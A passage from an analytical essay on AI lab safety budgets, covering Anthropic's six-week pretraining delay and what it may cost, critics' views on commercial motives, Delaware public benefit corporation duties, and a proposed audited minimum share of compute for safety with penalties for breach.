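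Anthropic made a larger move on 30 November, when Amodei announced that it would postpone its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the delay will last at least six weeks and that Anthropic will extend it if progress on safety is unsatisfactory. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay.

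Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the teams that train and run its models. It was now moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. It had also built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research on making future models more capable.

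A hundred people are about 2 percent of Anthropic's 5,300 employees and nearly as many as the 119 full-time safety staff that Glass.ai counted there, a figure Anthropic considers much too low. But a good part of the work these hundred people do is computer security. Preventing model theft protects the public, since a thief could remove the model's safeguards. It also protects the company's most valuable property, so Anthropic would have reasons to pay for it even if it cared only about profit.

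Amodei called the delay substantial because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Scripps News reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models and that Amodei described the resulting delays as costly. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes him as writing that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. In its prospectus, Anthropic similarly warns investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue.

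None of these statements includes a dollar figure, but the company's growth can be used to estimate a rough upper limit on the cost of the delay. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45 percent in three months, according to thezvi. If growth continued at that rate and came entirely from new models, delaying every new model by six weeks would leave later revenue about 16 percent lower than it would otherwise have been. For a $16.8 billion quarter, that is a loss of $2.6 billion. The true cost is probably much smaller, because existing models can still win new customers and researchers can keep running experiments until January.

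A delay is also an inefficient way to help safety if the lab doesn't use the time well. Losing six weeks in an 18-month development period slows progress by about 7 percent. For the same slowdown under Gan's square-root rule, a lab could move 13 percent of its research compute from capability to safety, raising safety's share from 6 to 19 percent for the whole 18 months. The delay may still be the better choice when the lab has to fix a particular weakness before training begins, such as inadequate protection of model weights.

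### Whether caution is also good business

Some critics think the labs' warnings serve their commercial interests. In the Associated Press article *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026), Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, said the big labs are using safety to keep smaller competitors out of their industry. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI over safety concerns, fears that the talk will use up the political will to do something effective. Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI said it had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

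Other critics see mixed motives. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute believes that many people in the industry are sincere about safety, but he warns in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* against letting the companies form a "safety cartel". Kristy Loke of King's College London finds it suspicious that American labs want to slow down just as Chinese models are undercutting them on price.

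Anthropic's delay has attracted similar suspicion. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that the only evidence for the original November date and the new one comes from the company's own documents. The prospectus, filed on 26 October, disclosed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors. Five weeks later, and eleven days after the shares began trading, Amodei presented the delay to the public as a safety measure. The author still believes that Anthropic did move something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

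The stock market provides little evidence about the cost of the delay or whether investors welcomed it. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, but the index provider MSCI was adding the company to its indexes that day, so index funds had to buy the shares at any price.

A company can be right to be careful even if it profits from doing so. Its motive matters mainly for predicting what it will do later. If Anthropic delays training partly because caution attracts customers, staff and investors, it may stop delaying when they lose interest in caution, which is a reason to want commitments that outsiders can check.

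How much a safety rule keeps out competitors depends on the kind of rule. If testing and audits cost every lab $50 million a year, that would be less than 0.1 percent of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but 10 percent of the revenue of a lab that takes in $500 million. A rule that sets a minimum share of compute for safety takes the same fraction from both, so it protects the larger company less, especially if the auditor's fee also depends on size.

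### What directors may and must weigh

OpenAI's for-profit company and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations, which aim to make a profit but also name a public benefit in their charters. Section 365 of Delaware's General Corporation Law requires directors of these companies to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the named public benefit.

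The law sets no weights for this balance. Directors meet their duties if they have informed themselves, have no conflict of interest, and don't choose something that nobody of ordinary, sound judgement would approve. A board could approve a six-week delay that lowered profits. It could double the safety budget or, after studying the question properly, halve it. In the earlier illustration, a company that counted only its own losses would spend $22 billion on safety, while society would want $148 billion. The directors of a public benefit corporation may choose almost any amount in between.

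Directors of an ordinary company can fund safety too, if they can connect the spending to the company's long-term value. A public benefit corporation's board can openly spend more than that value would justify, for the sake of other people.

Few people can challenge the balance in court. The directors owe no duty to the people a model might harm, so those people would have to sue the company for the damage itself. Shareholders can sue over the balance if together they hold at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At Anthropic's closing price on 30 November, $2 million would buy about 18,800 shares. Listing therefore makes it much easier for shareholders to sue, whether they think the board spends too much on safety or too little, but either case would be hard to win.

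The company must also report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit. This report could be a natural place to publish a safety share, but the law doesn't require one and lets the board choose the measures. Securities law also prohibits the company from misleading investors. Anthropic has told them that safety may reduce revenue, so they would struggle to claim later that they weren't warned. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*) that the company was asking investors to fund a race while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety. He considers this a governance problem rather than an ordinary technology risk.

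OpenAI's directors have a stricter duty on paper. When the company restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general announced that directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. It isn't clear whether allocating compute counts as such a question. If it does, a director couldn't lawfully vote against a safety project on the grounds that the chips would earn more from customers.

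Control over safety spending depends largely on who chooses the directors. thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the founders will largely control the company through a special share, and that together with employees they can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the mission. On this reading, ordinary shareholders would struggle to force a cut in safety spending, but nobody outside the company could stop the founders from making one.

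### A budget rule that outsiders can check

The Superalignment pledge shows which details a rule has to settle. The numbers in the last column are only an example. Four percent of all compute is about what Anthropic's safety research already gets, according to the earlier estimate.

| Element | OpenAI's 2023 pledge | A rule that outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Total | compute "secured to date" | all compute the lab owns or rents, in chip-hours weighted by the speed of the chip |
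| Period | four years | every year, with a lower minimum for each quarter |
| Minimum | 20 percent | 4 percent over the year and 3 percent in any quarter |
| Definition of safety | superintelligence alignment, by any team | a published list of research areas, with monitoring and security reported separately |
| Spillover | not mentioned | full, half or no credit, depending on how much the project advances capability |
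| Audit | none | an outside auditor with access to the record of jobs |
| Breach | no consequence | the lab repays twice the shortfall before its next large training run |

Weighting the chip-hours prevents a lab from meeting the minimum with its oldest chips. Because the minimum is a share of all compute, the safety budget grows when the lab buys chips for customers, and the lab can't lower it by relabelling research as something else.

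The quarterly minimum limits how much safety work a lab can put off. Suppose a lab's compute grows by 20 percent a quarter. With only a yearly minimum of 4 percent, it could give safety nothing for nine months and then 12.4 percent of its compute in the last quarter, when the safety team would probably have too few projects ready to use it. If the lab must also give safety at least 3 percent every quarter, it can leave no more than 6.1 percent for the last quarter.

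A minimum share of compute for safety shouldn't force people to waste chips. If the safety team can't use all its compute, the lab could carry some over to the next quarter or lend it to outside researchers. The lab should also publish how many of the team's requests it refused, since the share alone doesn't show whether the team has enough.

A lab's private accounts should count safety work in full even when it also advances capability. A binding minimum should instead give such projects half credit or none, which removes most of the temptation to pick or relabel projects for what they add to capability. Auditors could not measure this spillover precisely, so three levels of credit (full, half or none) are better than a formula. A lab might then neglect some useful safety work with a lot of spillover, though it would still have commercial reasons to do that work.

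### What the auditor would do

An auditor could check a lab's safety compute without understanding everything the lab does. It could draw a random sample from the lab's record of jobs labelled as safety, with larger jobs more likely to be picked, and ask to see the code and results. If 10 percent of the labelled compute went to something else, a sample of 50 jobs would have a 99.5 percent chance of including at least one mislabelled job. If only 2 percent did, the auditor would need about 150 jobs for a 95 percent chance.

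A sample of 150 is also large enough to correct the figure. If 10 percent of the sampled compute turned out to be mislabelled, the standard error would be about 2.4 percentage points of the safety budget. For a lab that reports spending 4 percent of its compute on safety, that is only 0.1 percentage points of its total compute, whereas a company-wide audit may be wrong by several percent of the total. The auditor would still need invoices from cloud providers and chip suppliers to check that the lab had not left compute out of the total.

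It is uncertain whether labs would allow this. Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, told the Associated Press that the companies are proposing to set their own auditing terms and choose their own evaluators. Anthropic did let researchers from the nonprofit METR examine its internal data and interview staff from August to October 2026, but Tech Trenches notes that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. thezvi thinks the labs are more open than before but still fall short of the employee-like access they promised, because they have trade secrets to protect. Labs should find a budget audit easier to accept, since most of it concerns who used which chips and for how long. The same record could show whether Anthropic keeps to its 14-day rule, which nobody outside the company seems to be checking so far.

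A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can replace one that is too strict. A regulator, or an industry body that all the labs help fund, could instead assign auditors and rotate them every few years.

### What happens after a breach

The penalty has to outweigh what the lab gains by breaking the rule. In the earlier example of a lab with 100,000 chips, safety research gets 3,600, so under a 4 percent minimum the lab would be 400 short. If each block of 10,000 chips earns $30 million a month elsewhere, the lab gains $3.6 million a quarter. Suppose it has to repay a multiple *m* of the missing compute, and the auditor detects the shortfall with probability *d*. Cheating then costs more than it gains, on average, only if

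*m* > 1 / *d*.

Repaying double the amount withheld is enough if the auditor catches more than half of all shortfalls. If the auditor catches only a quarter, the lab would have to repay more than four times what it withheld. Tying the repayment to the next large training run makes the repayment harder to postpone, because the people who want the new model then have a reason to make sure the safety team gets its chips.

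A company that imposes this penalty on itself can also cancel it. Writing the minimum into its charter would make that harder, because changing a charter normally takes a vote of the directors and the shareholders, although at Anthropic the founders might control that vote. Reporting the share in its filings as a listed company would be a weaker step. A false figure could lead to legal claims, but the company could still lower the budget if it reported the change honestly. In either case, it should announce a reduction some months before it takes effect. That would allow for Altman's point about a fast-changing field, and staff would not first learn of the change when their requests were refused.

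No AI law in force in the United States or the European Union requires a lab to spend a minimum share on safety. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate, adversarially test and secure them, and to report serious incidents. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Labs have to spend money to comply, but neither law specifies how much. Amodei's legislative proposals include a 60- to 90-day wait before a lab can use a much stronger new model to improve future ones, but no minimum share for safety either.

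A legal minimum share for safety spending would have a precedent in American health insurance. Under the Affordable Care Act of 2010, insurers must spend at least 80 percent of premiums, or 85 percent for large employers' plans, on medical claims and on improving the quality of care. An insurer that spends less must refund the difference to its customers, and regulators average the figures over three years. Insurers had an incentive to stretch the definition, and in 2022 the federal government tightened the rules after finding that some had counted overheads such as office space and marketing as quality improvement. A safety minimum would face the same problem and be harder to enforce, because safety research is harder to distinguish from capability research than a medical bill is from a marketing bill.
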